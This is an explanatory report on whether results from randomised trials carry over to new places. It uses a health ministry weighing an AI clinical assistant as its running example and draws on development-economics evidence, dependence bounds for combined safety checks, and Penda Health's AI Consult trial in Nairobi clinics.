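*y* is the outcome, *x* is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, and *w* collects causes that add to the outcome regardless of the treatment. β is the amount the treatment contributes for a particular person or clinic, and it depends on the support factors. A randomised trial estimates the average of β over its participants, but nobody can observe β for any one of them.

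Suppose the assistant's warnings help only when the clinic has the right drug and the clinician has time to act. In a trial abroad, the assistant prevented 30 treatment failures per 10,000 visits, and both conditions held in 75% of visits. It therefore prevented 40 failures per 10,000 visits where both conditions held and none in the other visits. If both hold in only 20% of the ministry's visits, the assistant will prevent 8 failures per 10,000 visits overall, even though its warnings are as accurate as they were in the trial.

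Deaton and Cartwright (2018) argue that a trial average, even a perfectly accurate one, is a fact about the trial's own sample. They object that people often assume it applies elsewhere unless somebody proves otherwise. They want the argument for applying it elsewhere to be as careful as the trial itself, not a "loose declaration of simile". They allow that a drug may sometimes work the same way everywhere, though even then not at every stage of a disease.

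Their other complaint is about averages that depend on a few extreme cases. They simulated trials of a treatment that had large effects on rare individuals but a true average effect of zero. Standard tests wrongly found an effect in 14% of trials with 25 people in each arm and 6% of trials with 500 in each arm, against the 5% that such tests normally allow. Harm from a clinical assistant is probably skewed in this way, with most patients unharmed and a few harmed severely. Repeating a small trial elsewhere may not help, because the results can be skewed in the same direction.

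Cartwright instead proposes tracing the causal process in the particular place, step by step, and writing down what each step needs and what could derail it. Engineers analyse safety controls in a similar way in system-theoretic process analysis. For the assistant, a power cut or an officer who has learned to dismiss every alert might derail a step. The evidence would come from stock registers, interviews, earlier studies and common knowledge. Cartwright accepts that this isn't rigorous in the way a trial is, and thinks people overvalue rigour. The weakness is that an analyst can always add or leave out a step, so two honest analysts could trace different processes.

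### Carry over the mechanism, not the number

Bates and Glennerster, who worked at J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of social programmes, answer the sceptics in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Generalizability Puzzle* (2017). They reject the view that a trial in Kenya can say nothing about Rwanda, and also the view that every country must run its own trial first. A forecaster should carry over the mechanism, the reason people responded as they did, and ask four questions:

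1. What are the separate steps in the theory behind the programme?
2. Do the local conditions hold for that theory to apply?
3. How strong is the evidence that people generally behave as the theory requires?
4. Can the local organisation carry out the programme well?

Their best example is a programme they advised against. In Kenya, showing teenagers a 10-minute video and figures on HIV among older men cut pregnancies between teenage girls and older men by more than 60%. In 2013, Rwanda's government asked whether the programme would work there. It was meant to work by teaching girls that older men were riskier partners, but a two-week survey found that most Rwandan girls already knew this.

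The Rwandan students surveyed also greatly overestimated the overall danger. In Rwanda, 1.7% of men aged 25 to 29 had HIV, compared with 28% in the Kenyan district, but 42% of the students thought the rate for men in their twenties was above 20%. Accurate figures might have led girls to have more unprotected sex, so a programme that protected girls in Kenya could have harmed them in Rwanda. J-PAL recommended looking at other approaches. The survey was inexpensive and had no control group, but it was more useful to Rwanda than a second Kenyan trial would have been.

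The same four questions apply to the clinical assistant. The theory is that the software flags a mistake, the officer reads the warning and has time to act, and the drug is in stock. The ministry could check whether these conditions hold locally with stock registers and two weeks of observation. To judge whether officers would act on a warning, it could use studies of any kind of warning to clinicians, from any country, which provide far more evidence than the few trials of AI assistants. The last question is whether the tablets would be kept charged and the supervisors trained.

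But Rwanda was an easy case, because the key condition plainly failed. In the clinics, the drug and the time will each be available on some days and not others, and four yes-or-no questions can't turn that into a forecast. Cartwright's equation can, provided the mechanism looks the same, by multiplying the 40 per 10,000 from visits where both conditions held by the local share of such visits. The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests, and mostly about how much general knowledge of behaviour there is to carry over. Bates and Glennerster admit to having little evidence on exactly why the Kenyan programme worked.

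The assistant's harms also depend on support factors, but different ones from its benefits. A warning helps only if the clinic has the right drug and someone has time to act, while dangerous advice does harm if nobody catches it. A poorer clinic is short of drugs, time and second opinions, so moving the assistant there reduces the benefit and increases the harm. A forecaster who scales both down by the same factor will make the assistant look safer than it is.

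Bates and Glennerster also say that if a vaccination incentive failed in Sierra Leone because nobody could deliver it, the original finding about behaviour would still hold. That is a reasonable way to judge the theory, but a ministry forecasting harm has to count the injuries whether the theory was wrong or the delivery failed.

### Why results fail to travel

In development economics, the same few reasons keep coming up for why a result from one place does not hold in another. Economists have also repeated trials across countries to measure how large the resulting errors are.

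One reason a result from one place may not hold in another is that the people differ. The World Bank blog post *External Validity Musings*, by Florence Kondylis and John Loeser, cites evidence that small loans help people who already run a business more than people who have yet to start one. New factory jobs led women in Bangladesh to stay in education longer and men in Mexico to leave earlier.

Results also depend on when a trial runs. Drought shrinks the gains from farming programmes, so a trial in a dry year gives a poor forecast for a normal one. The economists Mark Rosenzweig and Chris Udry suggest estimating how the effect changes with the weather, then averaging over how often each kind of year occurs. This is the same reweighting as before, applied to years instead of clinics. A pilot of the assistant that ran only outside malaria season would likewise give a poor forecast for the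 season itself.

The organisation running a programme can matter more than its design. *Generalization in the Tropics* (Peters, Langbein and Roberts, 2017) describes a Kenyan programme that worked when a non-governmental organisation ran it but not when the national government did. It also cites a finding that American electricity companies that joined energy-saving trials differed systematically from those that did not. Similarly, a clinic network that volunteers to test an AI assistant is probably better run than average.

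Some effects appear only at scale. If a few young men in a village receive cash, prices don't change, but if most of the village does, prices rise for everybody. One assistant that refers more patients to hospital helps, but 200 of them may fill the hospital. Long use can also change the clinics, for example if officers stop checking doses because the software does it, or if the ministry stops replacing pharmacists.

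Finally, the treatment may have changed. Bo and Galiani insist that external validity covers new people, places and times, but not a modified treatment. If a supplier replaces the model, the forecaster needs a separate argument that the new one behaves like the old one, however similar the clinics are.

Peters and colleagues checked how often researchers discuss such hazards. They read all 54 policy trials from developing countries that eight leading economics journals published between 2009 and 2014, and asked seven factual questions of each. Of these papers, 96% generalised beyond the people studied. The share that mentioned each hazard was much lower:

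| What the paper discussed | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Which wider population the result applies to, or limits on generalising | 77% |
| How the effect might change in the long run | 46% |
| What might happen if the programme grew | 44% |
| Whether participants knew they were in a study | 35% |
| How delivery in the trial differed from delivery in real life | 20% |

The last figure is the most worrying, because researchers or non-governmental organisations ran more than 60% of the programmes. The trials were also short, measuring effects an average of 17 months after treatment. Peters and colleagues were generous, counting a single mention as a yes, and they sent their answers to the lead authors, whose replies changed only 9 of 378. But they measured only what the papers reported, and a result may or may not hold elsewhere however many of the hazards its paper mentions.

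### The malaria campaign

Ireri and colleagues use the malaria campaign as their example of one hazard in places with different vulnerability and exposure. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) gives a longer history, which supports much of that reading and complicates the rest.

In 1955 the World Health Assembly approved a campaign to eradicate malaria. The campaign relied on DDT, an insecticide that kept killing mosquitoes for six months or more after being sprayed on house walls. Trials and national programmes in the late 1940s and early 1950s had shown that spraying could stop transmission, and that malaria did not always return when spraying ended. DDT seemed to work everywhere, but mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant to it by 1951, so the campaign's supporters wanted to act fast.

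The planners of the malaria eradication campaign believed they already knew all they needed to. They discouraged local changes to the central plan and dropped older measures such as draining marshes. Yet the early successes came from a narrow range of conditions, and critics in 1955 objected that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa. For a forecaster, this is the missing-condition problem, and more spraying trials in southern Europe could not have solved it.

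*The Global Health System* reports that the malaria campaign had considerable success in 25 countries, mainly relatively rich ones and islands, plus a few poor countries with good health services and seasonal malaria. Spraying stopped transmission, but keeping malaria away required a health service that could find the last cases. The campaign's expert committee suggested case rates at which a country could stop blanket spraying and told managers to be guided by what local services could do, but managers applied the rates as fixed thresholds.

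Sri Lanka had been a model for training malaria specialists, and specialists had known for 30 years that the country had periodic epidemics. Yet its surveillance system failed to react to four years of worsening figures, and an epidemic struck in 1968 and 1969. In 1969 the World Health Assembly conceded that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon. According to *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS*, countries could not keep their gains against malaria without well-developed public health infrastructure.

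Africa is a weaker example than it first appears. The campaign left out much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start, according to *The Global Health System*, and *A sticky situation* attributes its limited reach there to worries about operational and technical difficulties. Because of those worries, the method was never fully tried in the place where people most often say it failed. The hazard was also somewhat different, since Nájera and colleagues describe one of Africa's main malaria mosquitoes as highly efficient at spreading the disease. The campaign also ran short of money after the United States, which had supplied more than 85% of its special fund, stopped paying in 1963. Sri Lanka is a clearer warning, since the method worked there and then stopped working because the support it needed had lapsed.

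### Reporting a range when dependence is unknown

A forecaster who follows Cartwright's advice must combine separate facts about each step. The ministry may know from stock registers that the drug is available for 60% of visits, and from observation that the officer has time in 50%. It probably doesn't know how often both happen in the same visit. Multiplying gives 30%, but that is right only if the two are unrelated.

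The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out the limits that apply without that assumption. If two things happen with probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance that both happen is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of the two. For the drug and the time, the range is 10% to 50%. If the assistant prevents 40 treatment failures per 10,000 visits where both hold, it would prevent 4 to 20 per 10,000 visits overall, or 480 to 2,400 a year over 1.2 million visits.

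The same rule gives more alarming results for safety checks. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the example of two controls that fail 10% and 20% of the time. If they are independent, both fail together 2% of the time, but without evidence of independence, that rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. If the officer is the first control and a pharmacist the second, with 1,200 pieces of dangerous advice a year, assuming independence gives 24 injuries, but there could be as many as 120. Independence seems unlikely here, because a busy morning tires both people, and fluent, wrong advice may well fool both.

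*R-BED* treats overlapping harms similarly. If the ministry expects 40 injuries from wrong doses and 25 from missed diagnoses, and some patients may suffer both, the total number injured is between 40 and 65, and 65 is the safe figure to plan with.

Evaluators of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, face this problem whenever they have tested the parts separately. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses a Fréchet-style bound to certify how reliable a whole chain of agents is. It puts a confidence range around each measured rate to allow for small samples, then searches for the lowest overall reliability consistent with those ranges and with any data on the parts running together. It does not base certification on a standard model that would assume how the parts depend on one another where that dependence is unknown.

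*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives an illustrative example of a caregiving robot with three parts that work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. If every part has to work, those rates alone guarantee that the robot works at least 77% of the time. Multiplying them, which assumes the parts fail independently, gives 78.7%, only 1.7 points higher. If tests also show that each pair of parts fails together 2% of the time and all three fail together 0.4% of the time, the figure becomes exactly 82.6%. The paper's formula gives 83% from the pair data alone, which is above the exact figure and so can't serve as a guarantee. Shared failures make a system more reliable when every part must work, because the failures fall on fewer occasions, but they make a set of backups much less reliable.

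These limits account only for the unknown dependence. If the 10% and 20% rates come from foreign clinics with better-rested staff, the true number of injuries could exceed 120. The ministry has to check that each rate holds locally before combining them.

Even a wide range can be enough to make a decision. In the worst combination here, the assistant causes 120 serious injuries and prevents 480 treatment failures. If doctors judge one serious injury to be as bad as four treatment failures, the worst case breaks even and every other case favours the assistant. If they judge it to be as bad as ten treatment failures, the ministry needs a narrower range. The cheapest way to get one is to send an observer to a few clinics for two weeks to record whether each visit had both the drug and the time available.

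## What repeated trials in development economics found

Two weeks of observation in a few clinics would show the ministry whether the assistant's conditions hold there, but not how far results usually shift when a programme moves. Development economists have been measuring this shift for years, because they have tested some programmes, such as small loans, deworming pills and cash payments to families, in many countries. A researcher can hide one trial's result, predict it from the others and record how wrong the prediction was. Repeating this for every trial lets researchers measure external validity, which they could previously only argue about.

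### Real differences and chance

Five trials of one programme would give five different results even if it worked equally well everywhere, because each trial enrols different people. Part of the spread is therefore chance. The rest is between-site variation, the amount by which the true effect differs from one site to another. Statisticians write its standard deviation as τ. They also calculate I², the share of the total variation that is not due to chance:

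I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of a typical trial, which measures how far chance alone tends to move its result.

Suppose five countries test the clinical assistant and find that it prevents 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 treatment failures per 10,000 visits, each with a standard error of 10. The variance of the five results is 250. Chance accounts for 100 of that, which leaves 150 for τ². So τ is about 12 and I² is 60%.

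The average effect is 30. A forecaster who assumes that the effect is the same everywhere gets a 95% range of 21 to 39. Allowing for real differences widens the range for the average to 16 to 44. But the ministry wants to know about one more country, not the average, and the range for a sixth country is roughly 2 to 58. (Five trials are too few to pin down τ, so even this range is too narrow.)

I² is easy to misread because it rises with trial size. If each trial had enrolled four times as many patients, the standard error would fall to 5 and I² would rise to 86%, even though the countries would differ as much as before. τ is more useful for a forecast because it is in the same units as the effect and sets the width of the range.

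### How often earlier results predicted later ones

The largest collection of such evidence is in Vivalt (2020), *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* It covers 635 papers with 15,024 estimates for 20 types of programme, from bed nets to school meals. Vivalt grouped the results by programme and outcome, such as bed nets and malaria, and estimated how well each group's results would predict the result of a similar study elsewhere. According to Collins's online textbook chapter *Generalisability*, the prediction for the median group has the right sign 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and its size is off by about 249%.

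These two figures rest on far fewer than 15,024 estimates, because a study's result can only be predicted from studies with the same outcome. Vivalt's (2019) slides on an earlier draft give 649 results from 277 papers where at least two papers covered the same programme and outcome. In that draft, the predicted sign was right 67% of the time and the error was 215%, so the numbers depend somewhat on the method.

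The 249% also makes the error seem worse than it is, because it is a percentage of the average effect. A programme that does almost nothing will have a very large percentage error even if every prediction is close. An error of 5 is 250% of an average effect of 2 but only 10% of an average effect of 50. Getting the sign wrong also matters little when the true effect is almost zero.

Some programmes were far more predictable than others. In the draft, earlier results correctly predicted the sign of the effect at least 90% of the time for bed nets on malaria, conditional cash payments on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. For most outcomes of small loans and financial literacy training, earlier results predicted the sign only slightly better than chance. Vivalt suggests that health programmes and programmes with incentives may generalise better. An AI assistant that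 helps only if clinicians change what they do isn't clearly in that group, even though it is a health programme.

The cash payment studies also show why τ and I² can give opposite impressions. Across 36 studies of enrolment, τ was only about 0.03, or 3 percentage points if enrolment is a proportion, even though I² was 96%. I² was high because the studies were so precise that nearly all the variation between their results was real. That variation was still small enough for one country's result to be a decent guide to the next.

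A ministry with only one foreign trial can't calculate τ, and estimating it from how much patients' responses vary within that trial seems unreliable. In a blog post on the research, Vivalt reports a correlation of 0.54 between variation within studies and τ² when averaging over all the studies of a programme, but a much noisier relationship for a single study. It seems safer to borrow τ from programmes that work in a similar way, such as computer reminders to clinicians, and to treat the choice of programmes as another reference-class problem.

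Foreign evidence can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Collins describes how the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared two sets of trials of nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice. In trials published in academic journals, the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two American "nudge units", the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals preferring to publish impressive results, a problem that small trials made worse. A forecaster who averaged the published trials would have a narrow range around an estimate that was too high.

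The forum post *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development...* reports that Rachel Glennerster, whose four questions about mechanisms appeared earlier, thinks generalising is much less of a problem than Vivalt does and is not convinced by Vivalt's way of measuring it. Vivalt replies there that small details of implementation may often cancel the advantage of knowing the mechanism, but admits to having no convincing evidence for this yet. Vivalt does have evidence that people worry too much about location, because in the data a result from Kenya did not predict other results in Kenya very well either.

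### Seven trials of small loans

Microcredit, or small loans to poor households, looks like one of the least predictable programmes in Vivalt's data. *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) reanalysed household data from seven randomised trials in Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines, and found less real variation between them than the raw results suggest.

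The method is partial pooling. An analyst could take each country's result at face value, which wastes what the other trials found. The opposite extreme is to replace every result with the average, which assumes that τ is zero. Partial pooling sits between them and moves each result part of the way towards the average:

estimate for a country = ω × average + (1 − ω) × the country's own result, where ω = σ² / (τ² + σ²)

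In the invented example, ω is 100/250, or 0.4. The country that measured 50 gets an estimate of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50, or 42. If its trial had been small, with a standard error of 20, ω would be 0.73 and the estimate would be about 35, because a less precise result gets less weight. The calculation estimates every country's effect together with the average and τ, so a few extreme results from small samples don't make the countries look more different than they are.

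This mattered for microcredit because the precise results were nearly all close to zero and the scattered ones were imprecise. Meager attributes about 60% of the observed variation to chance, averaged over six outcomes and three ways of measuring the share. On the conventional measure, ω, the share was 50% for business profits and only 20% for spending on "temptation goods" such as alcohol. A sceptic could therefore fairly call the agreement between countries moderate.

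In a 2019 draft, Vivalt attributed only 9% of the variation across all programmes to chance. This conflicts with Meager's result less than it seems to, because Meager used seven randomised trials of similar loans, while Vivalt's microcredit studies included some without random assignment, and other programmes had larger or more precise trials.

Meager estimates that access to loans raised household business profits by an average of about $7 every two weeks, adjusted for local prices. Households without access made about $95 over the same period. Meager also forecasts the effect at the next comparable site, giving a 25% chance that it is negative, a 50% chance that it is between zero and $11, and a 25% chance that it is higher. The 95% range for this forecast is almost three times as wide as the one from a simple regression on all the data.

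Profits without the loans differed so much between countries that the model barely pooled them, but the effect of the loans differed much less. If this holds for clinics, the ministry could rely more on foreign estimates of the change in treatment failures than on foreign estimates of the failure rate itself. It may not hold, because effects can easily be similar across countries when they are all close to zero. A clinical assistant worth using would have a larger effect, which could vary more.

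Households without a business before the loans arrived gained almost no profit in any country. Those with one gained more on average, but the amount varied widely between countries. The effect on this group was large and statistically significant in the Indian trial, but the other countries did not consistently repeat it. When a supplier advertises the subgroup with the best results, those results may therefore be the least likely in the trial to hold elsewhere.

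Partial pooling requires the sites to be exchangeable, which roughly means that nobody could have ranked their effects in advance. Meager leaves policymakers to judge whether their own setting qualifies. If the ministry's clinics have fewer staff than every clinic in the trials, it already has good reason to expect a smaller benefit, and it should not treat its setting as exchangeable with the trial sites.

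### The same teachers under a charity and a government

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that varied which organisation ran a programme and kept almost everything else the same. Earlier trials had found that pupils learned more when charities paid schools to hire extra teachers on short contracts, which the school could decline to renew. Kenya's government was planning to do this nationwide. Of 192 government primary schools, the researchers randomly assigned 64 to have a contract teacher under the charity World Vision, 64 to have one under the Ministry of Education, and 64 to have none. The contracts were identical under both organisations.

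Pupils sat tests in mathematics and English 17 months after the teachers started. The results, in standard deviations of pupils' scores, depend on whether the analysis adjusts for how the schools did before the programme:

| Analysis | Charity | Government | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Adjusted for each school's earlier scores | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Change within each school | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

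A gain of 0.18 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 57th percentile, and that gain disappeared when the government ran the program. Bold and colleagues prefer the adjusted figures because the government's schools happened to start ahead, so similar final scores meant less progress. This choice is reasonable, but the main finding depends on it. Even after adjustment, the gap is only about twice its standard error.

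The government filled the post at some time in 88% of its schools, against 86% for the charity, though its teachers stayed for 11.6 months on average, against 13.0. The researchers point to what happened around the contracts rather than to a simple failure to hire. Four months into the trial, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. The government's teachers probably stopped believing that their jobs depended on their performance. They also waited longer for their salaries, and their schools got fewer monitoring visits. Only the late salaries were significantly linked to poorer results.

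Some versions of the programme did work under the government. Scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations when the government hired teachers centrally, paid them the higher salary and trained parents' committees to supervise them. Without the training, scores fell by 0.25 standard deviations, though that fall could be due to chance. Each of these two versions was tried in only four schools, so neither figure is reliable, but the national programme resembled the version without training.

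A small charity-run trial could not have revealed a union dispute over 18,000 jobs, because the dispute arose from the size of the programme. The health ministry's pilot could also mislead if the supplier runs it. If the supplier's staff visit each clinic weekly and repair the tablets, the pilot measures the combined effect of the assistant and the supplier's support. A ministry that wants to forecast harm under its own management should use its own supervisors and its usual budget, even if the results are worse. Across many programmes, Vivalt also found smaller effects when governments ran them, even after accounting for study size. Bold and colleagues note that governments can still succeed, as in large deworming campaigns.

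### Which local facts to collect first

Few programmes have had enough trials to show which differences between places make a prediction inaccurate. *From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2018) avoided this problem by using a natural experiment, in which chance takes the place of random assignment. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. Since parents mostly don't choose their children's sex, comparing these families with those whose first two are a boy and a girl shows the effect of having two of the same sex. Two economists had already measured this effect in the United States, and Dehejia and colleagues repeated the calculation more than 100 times, using census data from around the world going back to 1960.

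The effect ranged from slightly below zero to 15 percentage points, according to the researchers' summary for the International Growth Centre. They then tried to predict the effect in one country from the others. When two countries differed by one standard deviation in women's education, the prediction was off by about 5 percentage points, roughly the size of the average effect. The error was similar when output per person differed by one standard deviation, or $9,680. Physical distance between countries made little difference.

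Facts about the country reduced the error more than facts about the individual women. For a related outcome, whether the mother had a job, adjusting for country traits improved the predictions, but adjusting for individual traits did not. Most methods for transferring results adjust for individual traits, however, and trials routinely record age and sex but little about the institutions around the participants. Dehejia and colleagues point out that the same trait can have a different meaning in each place. For example, a 35-year-old woman in a poor country may respond quite differently from a 35-year-old woman in a rich one.

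More data helped only when researchers chose it well. Predictions from the most similar earlier case became accurate as cases accumulated, but the error from averaging every available case never shrank to zero. Data from a neighbouring country in the same year also predicted results better than data from the same country some years earlier, which is a reason to worry about relying on a two-year-old trial of an AI model.

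This suggests that the ministry should gather facts about the clinics and the health system before surveying patients. It should find out who will supervise the assistant and how often, how many staff work in each clinic, whether a second person checks prescriptions, and how often drugs run out. Then it should record how often treatment fails now. It can collect patients' ages and illnesses later, and clinic registers may already contain them. All this information is useful only if the foreign trial recorded the same facts about its own clinics, so emailing the trial team could be more useful than surveying patients.

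The evidence for this order is only suggestive. Having a third child is not much like catching a wrong dose, and Dehejia and colleagues admit that their natural experiment is imperfect on a global scale. Meager's results also fit this order, since interest rates and loan sizes predicted differences between countries better than trial design did, but seven trials can support only a rough ranking. A single fact may also explain little of the variation. In Vivalt's draft, the best available characteristic cut τ² by two thirds for deworming's effect on children's weight, but by only a fifth for cash payments' effect on enrolment.

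### Weak local evidence against strong foreign evidence

Suppose the ministry does have some local evidence about benefits. A few clinics have started using the assistant on their own, and they have 12 fewer treatment failures per 10,000 visits than other clinics. This comparison is biased, because clinics that volunteer for new software are probably different from the others. The five foreign trials, which don't have this bias, found an average of 30 fewer failures per 10,000 visits.

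Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, describe the choice as a weighted average:

forecast = α × foreign trial result + (1 − α) × local comparison

Guidelines that accept only rigorous evidence in effect set α to 1. Pritchett and Sandefur argue that this is often a mistake, partly for a logical reason. A biased local comparison measures the true effect plus the bias, so if such comparisons give 12 in one country and 48 in another, the true effects or the biases must differ. Applying the trial result of 30 to both countries assumes that the true effects are the same and the biases are −18 and +18. That could be true, but reviewers of evidence rarely state or defend the assumption.

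The rest is arithmetic. In the invented example, the typical error in applying the foreign average to a new country is about 14, the square root of 200. The typical error of a local comparison is

√(bias² + standard error²)

If the local comparison's bias is typically about 8 in either direction and its standard error is 6, its typical error is 10 and it is a better guide than the foreign average. If the bias is typically 20, the error is about 21 and the foreign average is better. When the errors of the two estimates are unrelated, the best forecast averages them, weighting each by one over its squared error. With a local error of 10, the foreign average gets a weight of one third and the local comparison two thirds, for a forecast of 18 and a typical error of about 8.

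Pritchett and Sandefur applied this reasoning to research on class sizes and private schools, and concluded that local comparisons were currently a better guide to policy than rigorous foreign estimates. Pritchett (2021), in *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, returned to the learning gap between private and public schools across many developing countries. Relying only on the rigorous estimates gave a prediction error three times as large as using each country's own biased comparison. Pritchett reports that rigorous foreign evidence also did worse for class size and microcredit.

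The score deserves some caution. Nobody observes the true effect in every country, so the threefold figure depends on what Pritchett calls plausible assumptions about bias. Critics of foreign trials also picked the three contests. Meager disputes the microcredit result because analyzing the trials one by one counts chance variation as real variation, which makes the foreign evidence look worse than it is. Forecasters can also use foreign evidence without relying on a single worldwide average. Dehejia and colleagues got accurate predictions by selecting similar countries and adjusting for the differences.

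Pritchett accepts part of this. He argues against the rule of ignoring all other evidence, and asks decision makers to weigh foreign trials against everything else they understand about the local situation. Vivalt draws a milder conclusion from similar facts, that trials still add to what people would otherwise believe and that researchers should keep running and using them, particularly when they are cheap. They disagree mostly about how large τ is compared with the bias in local data, which probably varies by subject.

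For harm, though, foreign evidence may be the better guide. If staff report one injury in a hundred, the local record understates injuries by a factor of 100, which is more than most differences between countries. The argument for weak local evidence assumes that the local numbers are biased only by who chose to take part, so it doesn't justify relying on a complaints file, which leaves out unreported harm.

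### Choosing where to run the next trial

Researchers usually run trials where a willing partner happens to work. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) studied where to run them if the aim is to forecast results elsewhere. They used data from South Asia on mobile money, which lets people send cash by phone. They modelled how the effect might vary between sites, then compared policies based on trials in the best sites with policies based on trials elsewhere. Picking sites at random led to large losses, as did picking the sites with the largest expected effects, where a supplier would probably want to run trials.

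*Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) chooses trial sites to minimise worst-case regret, the most a policymaker could lose by acting on the trial evidence instead of knowing the true effects. This doesn't require an advance estimate of how large the effects are likely to be. Choosing the sites is then a standard problem in geography, which is to place a fixed number of warehouses so that customers are as close as possible to one. Here the warehouses are trial sites, the customers are the places that need a forecast, and closeness means similarity.

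Suppose the ministry has six districts, with an average of 1, 1, 2, 5, 5 and 6 staff per clinic, and can afford pilots in two. If it pilots in a district with 1 and a district with 5, the differences in staffing between each remaining district and the pilot district most like it add up to 2. If it pilots in the two best-staffed districts, with 5 and 6, they add up to 11. The real calculation would use more traits than staffing, and someone would have to use the facts from the previous trials to decide how much each trait matters.

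Many experimenters would still prefer to draw the sites at random, because a random sample represents the whole country on average. The k-median paper acknowledges that leaving random selection out of its main analysis is an important limitation. A random draw would be hard to beat with 100 pilot districts, but with only two it could easily select the two best-staffed districts.

### Average benefits and rare harms

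Nearly all these studies measure averages, such as mean profits, mean test scores or the share of women who have a third child. AI risk often concerns severe harm to a few people, which an average can hide. Pritchett gives the example of a programme that produces a total gain of $100 for 100 households. Every household may have gained $1, or 99 may have lost $1 each while one gained $199. Meager found little evidence that microcredit generally harms borrowers, and put the chance of a negative average effect on profits at about 15%. That average does not show how many households ended up worse off. Meager treats effects on different parts of the distribution in separate work, because they need different models.

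Rare harms also make τ hard to estimate reliably. For example, ten pilot sites might each run 3,000 consultations, with a true rate of serious injury of 1 in 100,000 at five sites and 1 in 5,000 at the other five. The expected number of injuries would be 0.03 at each safer site and 0.6 at each more dangerous one. On average, seven or eight of the ten sites would report no injuries. An analyst would find almost no variation beyond chance and might conclude that the sites were alike, because the data were too thin to show the twentyfold difference in risk.

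The usual model also fits harm rates badly. It assumes that true effects spread symmetrically around an average, as test-score gains might, but harm rates can't go below zero and tend to differ by multiples. It therefore makes more sense to measure τ on the logarithm of the rate. If τ is 1 on the natural logarithm, the 95% range for a new site runs from a seventh of the typical rate to seven times it. A forecaster who takes τ from a study of average benefits and applies it to a harm rate will probably get a range that is much too narrow.

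The ministry can still measure how clinics differ in the steps that lead to harm, because some of those steps are common. It could give clinicians at each clinic 100 invented cases in which the assistant's advice is dangerous, and count how often they miss it. Staff would miss about one case in clinics where 1% of such errors get through and about 20 where 20% do, a difference that would be obvious in an afternoon. The test would probably understate the risk, since people pay more attention when they know they are being tested, but it would give the forecaster an estimate of how much clinics vary before anyone gets hurt.

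## Trials of AI tools in low-income settings

AI Consult, an assistant of the kind the ministry is considering, has been in use long enough for researchers to measure how often it flags a mistake, how staff respond and how patients fare. It belongs to Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, and runs inside the electronic medical record. When a clinical officer finishes typing in a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes to a language model and shows a coloured signal a few seconds later. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red shows a message that the officer must acknowledge before going on. The officer still makes every decision.

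NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert from the tool prompted the clinician to check his heart, where she heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A forecaster can't infer much from one such case, because news stories rarely cover visits in which a bad alert led to a worse outcome. Two large studies at Penda, run back to back in 2025, counted both the visits where alerts helped and those where they did harm.

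### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, gave an AI tool to a random half of the clinicians in each one, so 57 had it and 49 did not. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a one-month settling-in period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

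Those are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits with the tool, so the reviewers must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without it and 49% with it. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, 4.3% of those seen without the tool said they were not feeling better, against 3.8% of those seen with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than two in five patients. Most of what the reviewers called errors evidently did not leave patients ill by the time of the call.

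The reviewers also read notes without meeting the patients. The tool prompts officers to write more, and a fuller note can look like better care. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. When the team had another language model, GPT-4.1, rate the notes, its ratings showed a 22% fall in treatment errors, but Korom and colleagues concede that a model may favour notes that a model has already checked. Two physicians rating the same note often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model inside the tool, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

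Much of the effect seems to have come from coaching. In the first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the software would have recorded for officers without it. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached officers individually and told them how they ranked. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and stayed at about 40% among officers without the tool. The cut in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. (The two ranges overlap, and Penda was also fixing the prompts and the speed during that month.)

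Officers responded very differently to the same tool and coaching. The officer at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none, while the officer at the 90th percentile slipped back toward the end. If a ministry's staff resemble the second officer, they will benefit less than the Penda average.

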